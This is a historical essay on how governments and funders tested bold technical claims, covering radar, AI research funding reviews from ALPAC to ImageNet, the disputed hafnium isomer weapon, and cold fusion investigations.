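Secrecy made checking harder on both sides. American physicists had begun withholding papers on fission in 1940, which was sensible given the fear of Germany. The Academy committee thought a fission bomb would do only a tenth as much damage as TNT releasing the same energy, but it had heard that the British physicist G. I. Taylor expected equal damage. It couldn't judge who was right because it had not seen his calculation.

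### The death ray

Tizard's committee had begun with a much stranger idea, the "death ray". Inventors regularly offered one to Britain's Air Ministry. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the ministry had promised £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with one at 100 yards, but nobody collected the money. Early in 1935 the ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a radio research station, whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its pilot.

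According to the reconstruction in *Precursors to Radar* (Austin, 1999), warming a pilot by 2°C would have taken a transmitter of about 5 gigawatts, the output of several large modern power stations. Focusing the beam would have cut this to hundreds of kilowatts, but no country could generate that much power at the wavelengths required. However, Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that a bomber's metal wings would reflect enough of an ordinary radio signal for a receiver on the ground to detect. Watson-Watt worried that the result might be out by a factor of ten, but added that "even that would not be fatal".

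The ministry wanted a demonstration before going further, and Air Marshal Hugh Dowding provided £10,000 for experiments. On February 26, two weeks after the first draft of the detection memorandum, a bomber flew near a BBC transmitter at Daventry, and a receiver picked up the transmitter's signal reflected off the plane. Britain had twenty radar stations working by Easter 1939.

The same kind of rough calculation ruled out the death ray and kept the atomic bomb under consideration, so the method could reject physicists' ideas as well as support them. Both conclusions would have held even if the calculations had been far off. A bomber could carry 46 kilograms of uranium almost as easily as 600 grams, though a requirement of many tons would have made the idea useless. This approach needs accepted theory that connects the claim to something measurable, and such theory is much harder to find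 for warnings about advanced AI.

### Warnings that came true

People remember the atomic bomb warning because it was right. If it had been wrong, Einstein's letter would be a curiosity, and few people would have heard of Frisch and Peierls. The death ray is remembered mainly because it led to radar, and the inventors who failed to claim the £1,000 are forgotten. The case is good evidence about how to examine a warning, but it is almost no help in estimating how often warnings are correct, because the famous examples make it seem that nearly all of them are.

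Even this warning was only partly right. The physicists were right that a bomb was possible, but much of their urgency came from the fear that Germany would build one first, and Germany never came close. Compton's first report suggested that scattering radioactive material from aircraft might be the quickest military use of fission, perhaps from 1943, but Smyth wrote that the responsible authorities never seriously proposed doing so. Some of the physicists who correctly predicted the bomb also made these predictions, using the same physics, so a fair estimate of their reliability would have to include both.

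## Funding for machine intelligence, 1963 to 2012

The agencies that paid for research on artificial intelligence (AI) had no quick way to tell a sound promise from a wild one. The physicists who warned of the atomic bomb could estimate how much uranium it would need, but nobody could make a similar estimate for an intelligent machine. At first the agencies mostly trusted the researchers. They turned to outside critics when the results disappointed them, and later worked out how to test claims as the research went along.

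### Money for people

DARPA, known as ARPA until 1972, became a major funder of AI in 1963, when it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about $2.2 million for a computing project that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran DARPA's computing office, preferred to pick talented people and let them choose their own problems. DARPA gave similar support to John McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford and to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at what became Carnegie Mellon University.

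DARPA's approach to funding worked well for computing in general. The money helped develop time-sharing, for example, which let many people use one computer at once. But the approach gave DARPA little basis for judging predictions about AI. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would largely be solved within a generation. Neither of them specified a result to expect by, say, 1970 if his forecast was on course.

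### Translation and speech

The first close review of such promises concerned machine translation. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded research on it for about a decade when they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Labs. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the government's spending at about $20 million over ten years.

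The committee first concluded that the government didn't need more translation. One federal translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee then compared prices. The Air Force's rough machine translations from Russian, which people then corrected, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $33 from outside contractors, and the average document took 109 days. The federal service charged $16 per 1,000 English words. When people read uncorrected machine translations of physics texts, they were 21% slower and their comprehension was 29% lower than with human translations.

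ALPAC also printed sentences from a famous 1954 demonstration, which had made machine translation look half solved, next to the output of four current systems. The older sentences were easier to read, despite ten more years of work, because the demonstrators had used simple or selected text, while the newer systems translated an ordinary article on space biology.

The committee concluded that there was no foreseeable prospect of useful machine translation, but it wanted linguistics supported as a science. Pierce wrote a statement proposing $2.5 million to $3 million a year for research on language with computers, more than the average of $2 million a year the government had been spending on translation and related work. He wrote it because officials feared that the report, read alone, would end support for the whole field.

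By the time Nelson (1967) reported on the affair in *Science*, only a few American institutions still had translation projects. Pangeanic, a translation company, considers the report's impact somewhat exaggerated, since work continued at Wayne State University and elsewhere. Hutchins (1996) says that one appendix, an experiment in grading translations, had as much influence as the report itself.

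ALPAC's forecast held up for at least two decades. Its argument about need was weaker because ALPAC considered only what the government already bought. It dismissed the heavy demand for one free translation program, arguing that people's demand for almost anything free is insatiable. ALPAC was right about that, which is also why free machine translation eventually became so popular.

Pierce went on to attack speech recognition in a 1969 letter. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), which borrows the letter's title, summarizes his argument. Pierce argued that people hear only a small part of what others say and guess the rest. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. So a machine that recognized general speech would need roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce thought the research was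 a waste of money and had produced no solid knowledge. Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition for several years.

He was right that recognizing speech depends on guessing from context, but wrong about how much intelligence the guessing requires. Researchers at IBM and elsewhere later used large collections of text to estimate how likely each word was to follow the words before it, and these crude statistics supplied much of the context. ALPAC had quoted a similar argument from Victor Yngve of MIT, who said that adequate translation would require a machine that could "understand" the text. Both men had identified the real obstacle but assumed that a machine would have to overcome it the way people do.

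### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh University was pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, for an outsider's opinion. It published his survey with replies from four scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

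Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, such as machines that read print, and of computer models of the brain. He thought the third part, general work on robots and problem solving that he called a bridge between the other two, had largely failed. He largely blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider. If a program has 30 choices at each step, ten steps give 30^10, or about 590 trillion, sequences. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two steps further.

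Lighthill found that programs succeeded when people had built in detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, but that general-purpose programs were disappointing. Respected scientists had written to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. He compared this forecast with the field's earlier predictions and rightly didn't believe it.

He was less reliable on particular techniques. He thought that learning to recognize words from many speakers was feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and that reading handwriting looked completely out of reach. By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten checks.

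Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, made the best objection. He argued that Lighthill's middle category was basic research with its own aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behavior. Lighthill had defined it as a bridge between the other two categories and then criticized it for not connecting them. McCarthy complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers.

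The review was also less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that throughout his career he had believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) reports that the council was apparently worried about the cost of the computers. Lighthill had nothing to gain from AI funding, but the council that chose him could save money if he was unimpressed. He did make one good point in favor of open argument, which was that when military agencies such as ARPA pay for research, scientists tend to hide their disagreements to protect the total budget.

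Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. Lighthill had declined to base any decision on what might happen after 2000, because he thought such speculation too uncertain. That was a reasonable way to avoid hype, but it gave no weight to a technology that might matter enormously but take fifty years to develop.

### A thousand words in five years

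DARPA took the opposite course to Pierce on speech. In 1971 a group led by Newell proposed a set of targets for a five-year program called Speech Understanding Research. Each system had to:

- accept connected speech from many speakers
- handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, within a limited subject and grammar
- misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences
- use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech

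This was a very ambitious test, since almost nobody had worked with connected speech. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system passed it in 1976. It handled 1,011 words from five speakers and misunderstood about 5% of sentences, using roughly a tenth of the computing allowed. Harpy's designers had combined every permitted sentence and pronunciation into one network of about 15,000 states. The program searched for the path through the network that best matched the sound, dropping unlikely paths as it went.

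DARPA nevertheless declined to fund a second phase. Harpy needed about 28 million instructions for each second of speech, and its computer ran about 0.4 million a second, so one second of speech took more than a minute to process. Its grammar also allowed an average of only about 33 possible next words at any point. George Heilmeier, who by then ran DARPA and had written his list of questions for such proposals, wanted research with a clear military use, and Harpy hardly qualified because it was slow and answered questions about a document collection.

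These criticisms were fair, but most concerned things the targets had left out. The targets set the vocabulary size but put few limits on how predictable the sentences could be. Predictability greatly affects accuracy, so a developer could truthfully report very different results for the same system. In 1988 Sphinx, a later Carnegie Mellon system, recognized 96% of words when the grammar left it the equivalent of about 20 choices at each point, but only 71% when any of 997 words could follow any other.

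### Shared data and hidden tests

In the mid-1980s, Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, restarted the agency's funding for speech research by emphasizing evaluation. According to Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, no other sort of program could have been funded in America at the time. Wayne's approach became known as the common task method.

1. The funder defines a task and a formula for scoring it.
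2. Every team gets the same training data, such as recordings with correct transcripts.
3. On a fixed date, the teams receive new recordings without transcripts and send back what their systems heard.
4. An outside body scores all the results. For speech this was the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST.

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. A system that gets 12 words wrong, misses 5 and inserts 3 in a 200-word passage has an error rate of 20/200, or 10%.

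These rules made exaggeration much harder. A team couldn't pick flattering sentences, as the 1954 demonstrators had, or choose an easier grammar than its rivals. A program that had merely memorized its training data would do badly on the new recordings. The program manager could see who was ahead without deciding whose theory sounded best. According to a summary from AAAI, the association of AI researchers, DARPA's later successes in speech and language were due to this method, along with ambitious numerical targets and steady funding over several years.

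According to Church and Hestness, few papers on language processing had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but almost all did ten years later. They also worry that evaluation can turn into "mindless metrics", with publication depending on little more than a score. A shared test shows which method works best with the data and computers available at the time, so a funder who takes the result as a lasting judgment of the methods may drop one that needs more of both.

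### A billion dollars for Strategic Computing

DARPA ran its largest AI program of the period quite differently. The Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1983, partly in response to a Japanese plan for intelligent computers, and cost about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA planned it as a pyramid. New chips would make faster parallel computers possible, these would run better AI software, and the software would go into three military applications. The plan scheduled breakthroughs, so a delay at the bottom held up everything above it. The teams building the applications had to start with whatever computers they could buy.

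| Part of the program | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Drive itself across country on reconnaissance missions | Followed a road for about a kilometer at walking pace in 1985, and went faster later; DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s |
| Pilot's associate | Advise a fighter pilot in combat | Worked in simulations; never entered service |
| Naval battle management | Help commanders foresee events and plan responses | The Pacific Fleet used a system that helped reassign ships |
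| Parallel computers | Supply the speed that the AI software needed | Several companies built them, and the technology spread into scientific computing |

By its own stated goals the program mostly failed, though it left behind useful computers and much better speech recognition.

Defenders of DARPA's AI funding often cite DART, a tool for planning military transport. Planners used it as the United States moved forces to the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991. It let them change a plan and check within minutes whether the ships and aircraft could carry it out, which had previously taken days. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, reportedly said that DART had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years.

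That would be a remarkable return, but there doesn't seem to be a published calculation behind it. DART came from a later planning project with the Air Force and was not one of the applications promised in 1983. Much of its value came from a good database, clear graphics and ordinary simulation. If a conventional software company could have built most of it, the savings may be real but are weak evidence that the AI research was worth the money.

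DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles with a much better test. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest along a 142-mile desert course. Any eligible team could enter, teams paid most of their own costs, and DARPA revealed the exact route only about two hours before the start. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005, when five vehicles finished a 132-mile course and Stanford's won. Repeating the test cost DARPA little, and within nineteen months it disproved what a review panel might well have concluded after the first race, that the technology was decades away.

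### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks are the hardest case to judge because most funders neglected the method that turned out to work. A neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections until its output matches a set of examples. Frank Rosenblatt built an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the Navy. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to eventually walk, talk and be conscious.

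In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections could not do some very simple things, such as detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit fires when the total strength of its active inputs exceeds a threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so each connection must be stronger than t. But then the two together exceed 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly fires when both are on.

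Adding a second layer removes the problem, but a practical way to train multilayer networks became widely known only in 1986. Many people wrongly took the proof about single-layer networks as a verdict on the whole approach. Minsky ran a laboratory that competed with this work for funding, so he was hardly a neutral judge, but the mathematics is correct.

DARPA looked again at neural networks in 1987 and 1988, through a study run by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The study concluded that they were promising but needed much more computing power and proper comparisons with established methods. Jasper Lupo, a DARPA official, called the technology more important than the atom bomb, and there was talk of spending about $400 million over eight years. DARPA instead approved about $33 million for a little over two years, including tests of networks against conventional methods. Funding the work in stages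 was sensible. The networks performed respectably but were not decisively better, and DARPA didn't go on to the larger program. During the 1990s, other learning methods often matched them with less trouble.

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a program on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. It cost less than a million Canadian dollars a year and mostly paid for a scattered group of researchers, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, to meet and work together. By 2009 Hinton's students had set a record on a standard speech test that DARPA had helped create in the 1980s. DARPA started its own program on these deep neural networks the same year.

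The decisive result came in 2012, in an image-recognition contest that followed the common task method. Each team trained its system on about 1.2 million labeled photographs and then had to identify the objects in new ones, with five guesses per picture. The network built by Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

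Much of the method was old. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a broadly similar network to read handwritten digits, with about 7,300 examples and 10,000 adjustable numbers. The 2012 network had 60 million adjustable numbers, 6,000 times as many, and ran on graphics chips that did not exist in 1989. Nobody could have held the 2012 contest in 1990, however much they spent, because neither the photographs nor the computers were available. A funder who refused to spend $400 million on neural networks in 1988 therefore read the evidence correctly.

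Little support was left by the early 2000s, which is harder to excuse. Neural networks had already proved useful for reading checks, computers were getting faster every year, and the main objection was that the networks were too small. Those were good reasons to keep the research going, and doing so is inexpensive. One percent of DARPA's 2026 budget would support 43 neglected ideas for a year at a million dollars each. Neural networks had a working product and an obvious reason to expect improvement, but most unpopular ideas have neither, so choosing the 43 would be difficult.

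## Two disputed nuclear claims, the hafnium weapon and cold fusion

A funder that wants to support unpopular ideas also has to judge some that are unpopular because they are probably wrong. Two such ideas involved getting enormous amounts of nuclear energy from simple equipment. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had fused atomic nuclei in a jar at room temperature, a claim that became known as cold fusion. In 1999 a physicist in Texas reported that X-rays could make a rare form of the metal hafnium release its energy early, which suggested a new kind of bomb.

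American officials treated the two claims in opposite ways. DARPA began planning to manufacture the hafnium before anyone outside the original group had confirmed the effect. The Energy Department had no cold fusion program for more than thirty years, and then funded only experiments testing whether it was real.

### A dental X-ray machine

A nuclear isomer is a nucleus stuck in a high-energy state. Most nuclei in such a state lose the extra energy almost at once as gamma rays, but an isomer keeps it much longer, often because releasing it would require a large change in spin. The isomer hafnium-178m2 stores 2.45 million electron volts (MeV) per nucleus and has a half-life of 31 years, according to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004). A gram contains about 3.4 × 10²¹ nuclei, so it stores about 1.3 billion joules, roughly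 the energy of 300 kilograms of TNT.

A weapon would have to release that energy all at once. Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas had been looking for a trigger for years, at one time with money from the Star Wars missile-defense program. In 1998 his group put less than a microgram of the isomer on an upturned Styrofoam cup and aimed a dental X-ray machine at it. His students had bought the machine from a salvage business for $1,500, according to Weinberger (2004), in *Scary Things Come in Small Packages*. In January 1999 the group reported in *Physical Review Letters* that the X-rays had raised the count of gamma rays at two energies by a few percent. The machine's X-rays carried at most 90,000 electron volts each, so any X-ray that triggered a nucleus would have released at least 27 times its own energy.

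The increase was less than three standard deviations above the background. It could have been luck, particularly if the group had looked at many gamma-ray energies. With twenty energies, the chance that at least one shows a rise of at least two standard deviations through luck alone is about 37%. Peter Zimmerman, a nuclear physicist, recalls in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb* that the X-rays seemed to suppress the gamma rays at almost as many energies as they enhanced them. The data looked to him mostly like noise.

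Theory was a bigger obstacle. Critics soon pointed out that the nuclei would have had to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than physicists expected. *The (178m2)Hf Controversy*, a report from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, puts the factor at about ten million. This made the claim very unlikely, but the critics admitted a slight possibility that the atom's electrons were somehow passing energy to the nucleus.

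### Zimmerman's questions for JASON

Zimmerman was about to become chief scientist of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency when an intelligence official briefed him on hafnium. The Pentagon apparently had in mind a five-pound hand grenade with the force of two kilotons of TNT. Five pounds of the pure isomer stores only about 0.7 kilotons, so the grenade would have had to release nearly three times as much energy as it contained. Zimmerman thought the idea absurd, but he remembered the Navy's fruitless 1939 meeting with Enrico Fermi about uranium and did not want to repeat the Navy's mistake.

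He took the matter to JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government on technical questions. He asked, in substance:

- By what mechanism could X-rays speed up the decay, and does it agree with known physics?
- Has Collins's group actually shown faster decay?
- Could anyone make useful quantities of the isomer within 20 years?
- Could anyone get large numbers of the nuclei to release their energy almost simultaneously within 20 years?

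JASON answered no to every question, according to Zimmerman's summary. In 1999 a panel under Steven Koonin of Caltech called the result "a priori implausible" and the experiment "inconclusive, at best". The questions about quantity and simultaneous release were the most useful, because JASON could answer them without settling whether Collins was right. A bomb would need a chain reaction, in which gamma rays from one nucleus set off others. But the isomer gives off gamma rays all the time, so the reaction would start too early and scatter radioactive material with hardly any explosion. The weapon would also need so much shielding that it could not be small.

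The review had faults. It lasted one day, according to Weinberger, and Collins never spoke to the panel, though Physics Today reports that two of his coauthors did. But the panel went beyond theory and proposed a definitive experiment at a synchrotron, a large accelerator that produces extremely intense X-rays.

### The failed replications

John Becker of Livermore took up the suggestion with colleagues from the Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories, with funding from the Energy Department. The synchrotron at Argonne, near Chicago, produced X-rays about 100,000 times as intense as the dental machine's, so a real effect should have been unmistakable. The table lists the main experiments, with X-ray energies in thousands of electron volts (keV).

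| Experiment | X-rays | Change in the decay | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 1998 | Up to 90 keV, from the dental machine | Up a few percent at two gamma-ray energies | Critics: weak statistics, and about a million times above theory |
| Argonne, reported 2001 | 10 to 100 keV | None | Collins: aluminum in the target blocked X-rays below 20 keV |
| SPring-8 synchrotron, Japan, reported 2002 | Narrow beam, tuned to about 9.6 keV | Up by four standard deviations | Critics: the proposed mechanism is far too weak |
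| Argonne, 2002 | Down to 4 keV | None | Collins: the target held too little of the isomer |

Collins had some grounds for his objection about the aluminum. He had already published experiments suggesting that the trigger lay below 20 keV, and Becker's team took the objection seriously enough to build new targets without aluminum. He was less convincing when he complained to Metroactive that the team had never used X-rays of a single energy, which he compared to finding the right key for a lock. A beam with a broad range of energies includes the right one along with many others, and his own dental machine had produced such a beam.

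*Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers* (Hazi, 2006) reports that the Argonne experiments would have detected an effect one hundred-thousandth the size of the one Collins had claimed. James Carroll, a former student of Collins and a coauthor of the 1999 paper, looked for the effect with new collaborators and found nothing.

Even by Collins's own figures, hafnium could not be a useful energy source. The Japanese data suggested that one nucleus released its energy for about every 600 atoms that absorbed an X-ray. At roughly 10 keV each, those X-rays carried 6 MeV, but the nucleus released only 2.45 MeV. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford accelerator physicist, included other losses, such as X-rays absorbed by ordinary hafnium, and estimated that each release required 16 MeV. He also calculated that a chain reaction, which could in principle have avoided the need for this energy, was impossible.

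### DARPA plans for production

In 2002 the Pentagon asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center it funds, for another review. The institute's reviewers read hundreds of papers and found that the 1999 article "was flawed and should not have passed peer review". They supported basic research on isomers but warned against pushing it toward practical uses too soon. The Pentagon office responsible accepted these conclusions and decided to leave isomer research to universities.

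DARPA, which had ended its long sponsorship of JASON that year, instead backed the research through a program called Stimulated Isomer Energy Release. Its new manager, Martin Stickley, had earlier supported research by some of Collins's colleagues in Eastern Europe. At the end of 2002 DARPA also created a 12-member Hafnium Isomer Production Panel to work out how to make the isomer in quantity. The Pentagon first estimated that the isomer would cost more than $1 billion a gram, and some panel members thought the production facilities would cost $30 billion to $50 billion.

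One of Stickley's slides showed a grenade five inches across with a yield of two kilotons. A grenade that size made of solid hafnium would weigh about 14 kilograms.

DARPA awarded contracts worth about $7 million and planned to spend another $30 million in 2004 and 2005. Some of the money paid for tests of the trigger, but it went to Collins, Carroll and Pat McDaniel, who had all co-written the 1999 paper. Carroll, at least, was willing to report that he had found nothing. In *Scary Things That Don't Exist*, Weinberger (2008) thinks an initial look at hafnium was reasonable. Her main criticism is that DARPA should have paid an independent group to repeat the 1998 experiment. Becker's team had by then repeated it twice with Energy Department money, so DARPA could have used those results without paying for another test.

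The production panel came close to capture, in which the people who gain from a claim control how others judge it. Herrmannsfeldt, a member, begged the chairman, Ehsan Khan, to invite someone from the Argonne team to the first meeting, in May 2003. Herrmannsfeldt recalls that Khan refused because it "would be too disruptive". Collins did attend and told the panel that the Argonne work was "without merit". The panel's assignment was production, so it had no duty to ask whether the trigger existed. In August five of the 12 members, joined by ten outside experts, wrote to Stickley and Khan asking for an urgent independent review. By the following May DARPA had not arranged one.

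### The argument that Russia might be ahead

In a written statement to Weinberger, DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, defended the program partly by saying that countries of the former Soviet Union were interested in isomer weapons. He also raised the prospect of a suicide bomber with a few pounds of the material.

Zimmerman had heard a more elaborate version in his first briefing. It held that Russia had a large, expensive site whose purpose American intelligence did not know, and that because Russians had shown interest in isomers, they were probably developing them there.

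That inference is very weak, because the Russians could have been doing almost anything there. The argument can also become circular, with each country treating the other's interest as a reason for its own and both spending money for years on an effect that does not exist. A rival's interest can raise the stakes, but X-rays act on hafnium the same way in both countries, so the results from Argonne should have reassured Americans about Russian hafnium too.

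Weinberger gives an earlier example from the 1970s, when George Keegan, the chief of Air Force intelligence, became convinced that a secret site in Kazakhstan was developing a beam weapon that could destroy American missiles. The site turned out to have nothing to do with lasers, but the fear helped stimulate American research on beam weapons and, eventually, Star Wars.

Supporters of isomer weapons also pointed to the atomic bomb. In 2002 a Pentagon list of critical technologies said that less than six years had passed between the first paper on fission, in January 1939, and the use of the bomb in August 1945. The interval was more than six and a half years. More importantly, laboratories in several countries confirmed fission within weeks, whereas no independent group had confirmed the hafnium trigger after three years.

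Fear of rivals can also make a claim harder to check. Late in 2003 the State Department's nonproliferation bureau asked why scientists were openly discussing a possible new superbomb. Don Gemmell, a physicist at Argonne, replied that secrecy would only protect wasteful research from public scrutiny. He suggested looking for a chain reaction in sugar instead, because sugar was about as likely to work, easy to get and not radioactive.

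### Congress and the last test

Early in 2004 DARPA cut back the program. Weinberger reports that the two-year budget fell from $30 million to $7 million, while Physics Today reports that DARPA cut it roughly in half. DARPA also decided to hold off spending on production until experiments convinced most nuclear physicists that triggering was real. Confirming the effect before funding production was the right order, but DARPA adopted it more than a year after setting up the production panel.

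The administration still asked for $4 million for fiscal 2005. According to the American Institute of Physics's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004), the plans included finding out whether X-rays could release more than 50 times their own energy. Herrmannsfeldt's figures implied that Collins's Japanese data showed a return of about 0.15 times the energy put in.

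The House Armed Services Committee recommended ending the program because distinguished scientists had been unable to repeat the experiment. It was especially skeptical of research on production "before triggering is shown to be possible". The Senate committee also recommended removing the $4 million, but thought the subject deserved a smaller program of basic research. Congress then canceled the weapon project. Zimmerman recalls that the law forbade the Pentagon to spend any money on isomers. His account seems too strong, because Weinberger (2006) reports in *Superbomb* that the Army and Air Force still supported some isomer research unrelated to a bomb.

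The idea survived for a while with help from the Energy Department. By Zimmerman's account, the department supported one more test of the trigger, led by McDaniel at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York, although every reviewer had advised against it. The organizers invited critics to comment on the plans. In return, the critics had to agree to accept a positive result if the team followed their suggestions. Zimmerman proposed three safeguards:

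1. Take measurements with and without the target in place, to show what the instruments pick up on their own.
2. Repeat the runs with ordinary hafnium, which has no isomer energy to release.
3. Put a computer in charge of the runs, so that the experimenters do not know which target they are measuring and cannot adjust the instruments until a signal appears.

He says the organizers rejected all of them. The third would have mattered most, because the effect was supposed to be small and the data were noisy. McDaniel had already told Weinberger that some of his earlier runs had shown a stronger effect than in 1998 and that others had shown none.

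Accounts of the outcome differ. Zimmerman wrote that the results had never appeared. Wikipedia's *Hafnium controversy* claims that the test succeeded and that DARPA distributed a restricted report on it in February 2008, but cites nothing an outsider could check. The article also calls the team completely independent, which is hard to reconcile with McDaniel's name on the 1999 paper. Collins, replying in a letter that appeared in Fourmilab's *Imaginary Weapons* (2006), insisted that his group had run null experiments and that others had fully reproduced the results in "independent but black experiments", meaning secret ones.

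Secret experiments cannot provide independent verification, which means testing by people who gain nothing from the claim being true, because outsiders cannot find out who did the work or whether they used proper controls. The open evidence went against Collins. In *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium*, Hartouni (2008), who worked at Livermore, calculated the ratio of the energy a triggered isomer would release to the energy of the X-rays needed. The ratio was about 0.1 with Collins's original result and about one in a million with the limit from Argonne. Hartouni called practical use "highly improbable".

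Physicists have continued to study isomers without a weapons program. *The Creation and Destruction of Hf-178m2 Isomer by Neutron Interaction* (Hsu, Talbert and Ward, 2017) proposed a "yes or no" experiment that would fire neutrons at hafnium instead of X-rays. In 2018 another group reported releasing energy from a different isomer through the capture of electrons. Physicists in China repeated the work and saw no sign of the effect, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Physicists Reinvestigate Nuclear Excitation by Electron Capture Using Isomer Beam* (2022). Nobody planned a factory during the roughly four years before this independent test.

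### Heat without neutrons

Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced their cold fusion claim at a press conference in Utah on March 23, 1989. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium, a form with an extra neutron. The current drove deuterium into a rod of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They reported more heat than the electricity could have produced and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

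Physicists objected that such fusion should produce neutrons as well as heat. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release about 3.65 MeV on average, and roughly half the time they emit a neutron. Producing one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which would emit about 850 billion neutrons a second. Anyone standing a meter from an unshielded cell at that power would receive a fatal dose within an hour. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health, and they reported many millions of times fewer neutrons than fusion should have produced.

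Supporters of cold fusion answered that fusion inside a metal might produce helium and heat with almost no radiation. This would require two departures from known physics. The nuclei would have to overcome their electrical repulsion at room temperature and then fuse in a way that nobody had seen before.

The heat is hard to measure. Suppose a cell runs at 5 volts and 1 amp, so it takes in 5 watts. Splitting heavy water into gases uses about 1.54 watts, which normally leave with the gases, so the experimenter expects 3.46 watts of heat. If the gases recombine inside the cell without anyone noticing, they release the 1.54 watts as heat, and the cell seems to produce about 45% more heat than expected. Careful experimenters can rule out this mistake, but there are others like it.

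Excess heat is much weaker evidence of fusion than neutrons are. If detectors pick up more neutrons than the background level, at the energy that deuterium fusion gives them, fusion has almost certainly occurred, even if it produces no useful power. Excess heat shows only that some energy is unaccounted for, and the cause may be chemistry or a faulty measurement.

### Two reviews by the Energy Department

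The Energy Department appointed a panel within weeks of the announcement. In November 1989 the panel reported that it had found no convincing evidence of useful energy from cold fusion. It recommended against special funding or new research centers but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments through the usual funding channels. Utah had moved faster and set aside $5 million for cold fusion. The institute it created closed in 1991.

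Some researchers continued to report excess heat, and in 2004 the department agreed to look again. It asked 18 reviewers to consider a summary written by supporters of cold fusion, and some also heard presentations. The reviewers split about evenly on whether the evidence for excess heat was compelling. Of those who addressed whether nuclear reactions were the cause, two-thirds found the evidence inconclusive and only one found it convincing. Nearly all the reviewers thought that agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals, but they did not recommend a dedicated program.

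Both reviews accepted that the claim might be true without committing much money to it. But their advice was probably hard to follow. A cold fusion proposal submitted through the usual channels had to persuade ordinary peer reviewers, many of whom regarded the subject as discredited, and young scientists who worked on it risked their careers.

### Searches by Google and ARPA-E

Google avoided this difficulty by funding a search itself. From 2015 it spent about $10 million on a group of around 30 researchers, mostly at universities and a national laboratory, to look for cold fusion and publish whatever they found. In 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence for it. They had loaded palladium with deuterium and heated metal powders in hydrogen, but saw no excess heat that stood up to checking.

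However, the group could not rule the effect out. Supporters say it appears only when the palladium holds nearly one deuterium atom per palladium atom, and the group found such material extremely difficult to make and keep stable. Failing to detect the effect is weak evidence against it if the experiments never reached those conditions.

ARPA-E, the energy counterpart of DARPA, took up the question next, under the name low-energy nuclear reactions. The agency said in its *Announcement of Teaming Partner List for an upcoming Exploratory Topic* (2022) that it wanted evidence "convincing to the wider scientific community" and a rigorous way to decide whether the field should go forward. Its call for proposals, *Exploratory Topics* (2022), offered about $10 million in total for five to eight projects lasting up to 30 months. Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy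 nuclear reactions* (2023) reported that the agency chose eight teams that February.

The program was designed to distinguish excess heat from evidence of fusion. One team planned to combine neutron and gamma-ray detectors with an instrument that could measure heat to a millionth of a watt, so it could check whether any excess heat came with nuclear products. A $1.15 million grant to Texas Tech University was partly for detecting nuclear products for the other teams (ARPA-E, 2025). A shared laboratory like this is a good idea because the teams hoping to find fusion don't have to do all the checking themselves.

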